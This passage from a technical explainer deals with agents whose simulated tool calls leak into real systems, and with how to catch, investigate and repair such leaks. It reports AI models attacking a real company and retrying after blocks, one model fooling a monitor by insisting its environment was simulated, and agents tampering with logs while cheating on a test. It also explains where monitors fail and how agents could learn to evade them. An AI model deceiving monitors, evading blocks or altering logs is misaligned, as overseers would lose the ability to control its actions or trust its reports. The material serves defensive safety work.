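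A builder of a planning agent could run a cleaner experiment. The program tracks whether each call is simulated, so the builder can show the model the same directory listing once as a prediction and once as a real result, with everything else identical. A probe that could distinguish the two cases on new tasks would be responding to the context. Even then, it would need to be very accurate. A probe that caught 60% of leaks and wrongly flagged 30% of normal calls, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.7 allows, would be right in about one alarm in 5,000 at the leak rate above. Present probes are useful for research but can't be used to decide which calls to allow.

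Agents with an explicit plan offer a more direct signal. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent on the game Sokoban and tried to predict each agent's next five moves. For MuZero, they predicted all five correctly 40% of the time from the current position and move, and 87% of the time when they also used the simulated line of play that its search had visited most. For agents without an explicit plan, using their internal activity improved predictions only moderately.

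The 2024 result concerns small agents whose search directly selects their moves. A language model's written plan is less closely tied to what it does. Even for MuZero, the prediction was wrong 13% of the time, partly because the agent replans after every move. An alarm for every departure from the plan would go off frequently, whereas matching calls to commits lets an agent change its plan as long as it commits the new action.

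### Replaying monitors on the security incidents

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents in its security tests. One monitor was offline, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing an agent's actions afterwards and a second stage filtering the flags. Another was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

| Model in the incident | Actions flagged by the offline monitor | Actions blocked by auto mode |
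|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Only where the model wrote about the harm | 7% |

The first result is the most worrying. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Even a 1% rate would produce about 19 flags in a run of nearly 1,900 actions, but a harmless run of that length would produce as many if the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of normal actions. Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

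Removing the reasoning isn't always an improvement. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The harm was apparently hard to see from the calls and results alone. A monitor could read each run twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either reading looks bad. This would produce more false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the version without reasoning flags harmless runs.

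Auto mode blocked few of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like part of a normal exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block. Blocking an action also doesn't always end an attack. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a simple variation, which the classifier usually blocked too. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information.

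Anthropic also tried the classifiers that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks. These flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, including many before the model had reached the internet, so they would have stopped the permitted exercise as well as the incidents. An agent that is supposed to simulate destructive actions poses the same difficulty. The forbidden action and the permitted one look identical, so the monitor has to check where the call is going.

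These results suggest a rule for combining the evidence. What the agent writes may raise an alarm, but it should never cancel one. The signals that decide whether a leak has occurred should bypass the agent altogether:

- the executor's log of calls and results
- the record of commits
- the labels that show whether a result was predicted or observed
- the network traffic
- the state of the environment before and after

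The agent must not be able to change these records either. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in a separate incident at OpenAI, which reached the company Hugging Face, agents tried to tamper with logs while cheating on a test. An honest but confused agent could also damage a log by accident, for example by deleting old files to free disk space.

### What to do after a leak

The first step is to stop the executor and withdraw its passwords and keys. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, and calls may already be queued. Other agents with the same configuration should stop too, since they probably have the same fault. Anthropic began reviewing its security tests on Thursday 23 July 2026 and halted all of them that day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It had identified three incidents by Friday and notified the affected organisations on Monday. The two it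 managed to contact hadn't noticed anything, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that no harm occurred.

Next, someone should copy the logs to a place where neither the agent nor the repair work can alter them. The copy should include the full transcript, the simulated trajectories, the commits and the exact versions of the model, the parser and the settings. Restarting the agent first could destroy evidence, especially if it condenses its history. Raw transcripts are worth keeping even when a monitor already records alarms. After the fault with the contractor chats, Anthropic used raw transcripts to search the affected period again with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, The Next Web reports.

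The investigators then trace the call backwards from the executor. If the call had no commit, they look for the part of the program that misrouted it, such as a parser that reads the reasoning. If it had one, they check whether the agent chose the wrong label or relied on an imagined result. They can confirm the explanation by replaying the run in the expendable environment from just before the leak. They also need to find out why each gate let the call through. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a similar sequence, in which the company reconstructed what its agents had done, examined why the safeguards had failed and had outside advisers check the main findings.

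Finding one leak is also a reason to search older logs for others with the same cause. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Such a search should start from a complete list of runs that could have reached the real tools, even if they were configured to be isolated.

A repair should fix the cause of a leak and add a safeguard that wouldn't fail for the same reason. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, and then ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and now asks its partners to verify that isolation before every evaluation. For training, it built a modified classifier so that the model would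 not learn to evade it. If training penalises only the leaks that a monitor detects, an agent may learn to leak in ways that the monitor misses.

The retest starts with the case that failed and then repeats the whole procedure, because a repair to the parser or a gate can open a new path for leaks. Clean trials from before the repair no longer count in full, since they tested a different program. To claim again that fewer than 1 call in 10,000 leaks, the builder needs another 30,000 clean trials. The case that caused the leak should stay in the test for every later version.
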